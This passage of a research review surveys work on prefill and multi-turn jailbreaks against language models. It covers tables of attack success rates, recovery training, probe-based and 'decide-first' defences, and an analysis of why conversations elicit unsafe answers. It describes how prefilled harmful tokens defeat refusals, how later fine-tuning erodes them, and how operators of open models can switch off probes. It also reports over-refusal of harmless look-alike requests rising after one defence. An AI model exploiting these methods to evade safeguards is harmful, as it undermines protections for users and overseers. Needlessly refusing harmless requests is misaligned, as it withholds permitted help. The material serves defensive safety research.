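For the prefill test, Qi and colleagues gave the Llama chat model the first tokens of the prepared harmful answers. To counter this attack, they then trained the same model to refuse partway through an answer. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this training.

| Prefill depth (tokens) | Original model (%) | After recovery training (%) |
|---|---|---|
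| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

Prefilling the first five tokens of a harmful answer had about three-quarters of the effect of prefilling 40. After the first five, each additional token had much less effect, and over 40% of the attacks still failed with a 40-token prefill. Either the original training had some effect beyond the opening of the answer, or this small model often continued with text that GPT-4 did not classify as harmful.

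The recovery training used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half the time, the model saw the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100, and learned to produce the refusal next. In the other half, k was zero, as in ordinary safety training. The researchers mixed in harmless requests x′ with the model's original answers y′, which gives the training objective

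0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y′ | x′)].

Lowering the value on the left makes refusals more likely after a harmful start, and lowering the one on the right keeps ordinary answers as they were. A refusal may begin in the middle of a harmful sentence, which can make the text odd. The model's general quality changed little. In an automated comparison with an older model, its win rate went from 51.8% before the training to 49.5% after.

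The training also raised the KL divergence at later positions, so the low values in the original model were not inevitable. It made some attacks that use no prefill less successful too. The success rate of one such attack, which appends an automatically optimised string to the request, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same 330 requests. However, later training on harmful examples could still undo the protection, and the test used prefills of at most 40 tokens, well within the 100 covered in training.

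### Refusals at greater depths

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Strong models rarely write harmful answers that long, so the researchers trained a GPT model to give harmful answers and collected its output, which averaged over 3,500 tokens per answer. The requests came from four public datasets. For each prefill depth, the researchers gave a model that many tokens of an answer and checked the next 50 tokens it wrote for refusal phrases.

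On one dataset, a 25-token prefill reduced refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, even for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Across the four datasets and a range of open models, the average refusal rate fell to near zero as the prefill grew. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. Anthropic retired that model in June 2026, and the result can't be checked on newer Claude models that reject prefills.

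These refusal rates somewhat overstate the danger, because a model that stops at the sixtieth token or switches to harmless text counts as not refusing. Qi and colleagues' judge assessed harm in the answers, which may be one reason the attack success rate in their test levelled off at 57%.

Zhang and colleagues compared several defences, including the kind of recovery training that Qi and colleagues had introduced and a check that asks the model whether its previous response was harmful. Their own defences interrupt the answer at intervals and insert the marker that normally opens a new assistant reply. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards them and the original answer continues.

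The other version uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the inserted marker. The researchers trained it on conversations labelled as harmful or harmless, sampling the activity every 25 tokens. When the probe detects harm, the software stops the answer. The table shows how often each method made Gemma-2-9B refuse or stopped its answer after a 500-token prefill.

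| Method | AdvBench (%) | JailbreakBench (%) | HEx-PHI (%) | StrongREJECT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Recovery training | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Question about harm | 99.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| New reply marker, model continues | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| New reply marker, probe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Recovery training still helped at 500 tokens but missed about half of the harmful answers. The probe stayed near 100% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens and for every open model, including a DeepSeek model that seldom refused even after a new marker. The probe wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of Gemma's answers on seven ordinary benchmarks.

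### Recognising harm and acting on it

Gemma almost never refused after a 500-token prefill, yet it could usually identify the same text as harmful when asked. A model that fails to refuse may therefore still be able to recognise harm. Safety training doesn't always make that ability affect the next word the model produces.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the model detects the harm throughout its answer but does not express this while writing. But in their measurements, probes that read the last token of the answer were less accurate than those that read the inserted marker. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless answers became harder to tell apart at the last token as they grew longer. The marker may therefore cause the model to assess the text so far, as it has learned to do at the start of every reply, rather than only reveal an existing judgement.

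A probe can also succeed without the model using the same information. It finds whatever pattern best separates the examples, and 500 tokens of a blatantly harmful answer contain many patterns. The refusals that the model wrote after the marker are better evidence, because they show that the judgement can affect its output. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time with this method, even after 500-token prefills.

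Further training weakened refusals much more than recognition. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, a Gemma model with recovery training refused 10% of the time on 100-token prefills, down from 90%. The probe still caught over 99% after 1,000 steps. So a developer who adapts a model for customer service could remove its learned ability to stop partway through an answer while leaving intact the information a probe needs.

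The defence works only if the operator controls the software that produces the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who runs an open model can switch off the probe.

### A decision before the answer

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to use the importance of a reply's opening as a defence. Their models start every reply by assessing what the user wants and deciding whether to comply or refuse, before writing the answer. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on multi-turn attacks and harmless conversations. In the main version, the model earned a reward if its last decision in a conversation was correct and was followed by an answer.

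To see how much the decision controlled the answer, the researchers took the final turns of 104 attack conversations and wrote the decision themselves. Forcing a refusal made all the answers safe, even from models that had received the instructions but not the new training. Qi and colleagues found much the same with refusal openings. Forcing the models to comply made those without the new training much less safe, while the trained ones remained far safer. The training had therefore changed both what the models decided and how they wrote their answers.

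They then tested how deep this protection went by forcing a refusal and adding the first tokens of a harmful answer after it. Without the new training, a few of these prefilled tokens removed most of the safety in both models. The trained Llama stayed safe with much longer prefills, and its protection weakened gradually as they grew. The trained Qwen3 did only slightly better than the untrained version, and the difference disappeared with longer prefills.

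Ma and colleagues did not train the models to recover from prefills, so any gain in depth was a side effect. They don't explain why the gain was so much larger for Llama. One possible cause is that Qwen3 had its own reasoning text before the decision and Llama did not. Two models are too few to tell which result is typical, but a developer can't assume that training a better decision will also make the rest of the answer safer. Ma and colleagues' defence is not meant to cover attackers who can write part of the answer.

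The researchers also report a KL analysis in which the effect of training peaks near the decision and then fades. It scored every model on an ordinary reply from the original model. That reply contained no assessment or decision, and the researchers took the position of the decision from other replies. The peak is therefore weaker evidence about the decision's role than the tests in which they changed the decision directly.

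### Whether the opening also explains failures in conversations

According to Ma and colleagues, multi-turn attacks work for the same reason as prefills. The attacker steers the conversation until a compliant opening seems natural, and the rest of the harmful answer follows. But this explanation leaves out a step, because the conversation must first get the model to write the opening that a prefill supplies.

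Write C for an answer that opens by complying and R for one that opens with a refusal. The chance of an unsafe answer to request q after history h is then

P(unsafe | h, q) = P(C | h, q) × P(unsafe | C, h, q) + P(R | h, q) × P(unsafe | R, h, q).

A prefill can begin the model's answer with a compliant opening, which sets the probability of that opening, P(C | h, q), to 1. The shallow account explains why an unsafe answer is likely after such an opening, that is, why P(unsafe | C, h, q) is high. It does not explain why an hour of conversation should make a compliant opening more likely.

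Suppose a model's answers are unsafe 80% of the time after a compliant opening and 2% of the time after a refusal. If the model opens by complying 2% of the time without a history and 50% of the time after a long conversation, its rate of unsafe answers rises from about 4% to 41%. Recovery training that cut the 80% to 10% would lower the 41% to 6%. A remedy for shallow alignment could therefore make conversations safer, but its success would not show why the history makes compliant openings more common.

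Some evidence suggests that conversation histories affect a model's answer by changing how it begins. In Russinovich and colleagues' example with Llama-2, an earlier turn made a compliant first word almost certain. When Ma and colleagues forced a refusal, every answer was safe, even at the end of an attack conversation. Their defence also worked well against multi-turn attacks in general, raising the average safe-response rate over five test sets from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3. When they removed the decision from the defence but kept the assessment, safety dropped on every test set.

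Some of that improvement may come from the models becoming more cautious in general. On one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama's refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4%, and Qwen3's from 15.6% to 56.8%. An early decision can make a model safer in conversations whether or not shallow training caused the original failures.

Zhang and colleagues' results point to a limit of the shallow account. They tested automatically rewritten prompts on Gemma-2-9B, and one attack succeeded 94% of the time after the model was trained to recover from a harmful start, compared with 92% for the original model. The test used single prompts rather than conversations, but in both cases the model writes the opening of its own reply. The recovery training gave the model no protection against a request that had been made to look acceptable.

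Zhang and colleagues' test with the new reply marker is also evidence against treating a conversation as a long prefill. The marker usually restored refusals in Gemma and Claude, even with hundreds of harmful tokens directly before it. Every reply in a conversation starts with such a marker, yet models still give unsafe answers at later turns, so harmful text in the history can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the test added no new user message and its harmful text was more blatant than that in most multi-turn attacks.

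In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, earlier turns made a harmful answer look less harmful in the model's internal activity. In a deep prefill, Zhang and colleagues' probe instead became more reliable as the harmful text grew longer. This contrast is only a hint, because the two teams read the activity at different tokens and in mostly different models. If it holds up, a model with a prefill can still detect harm but fails to act on it, while a long conversation may weaken the detection itself.
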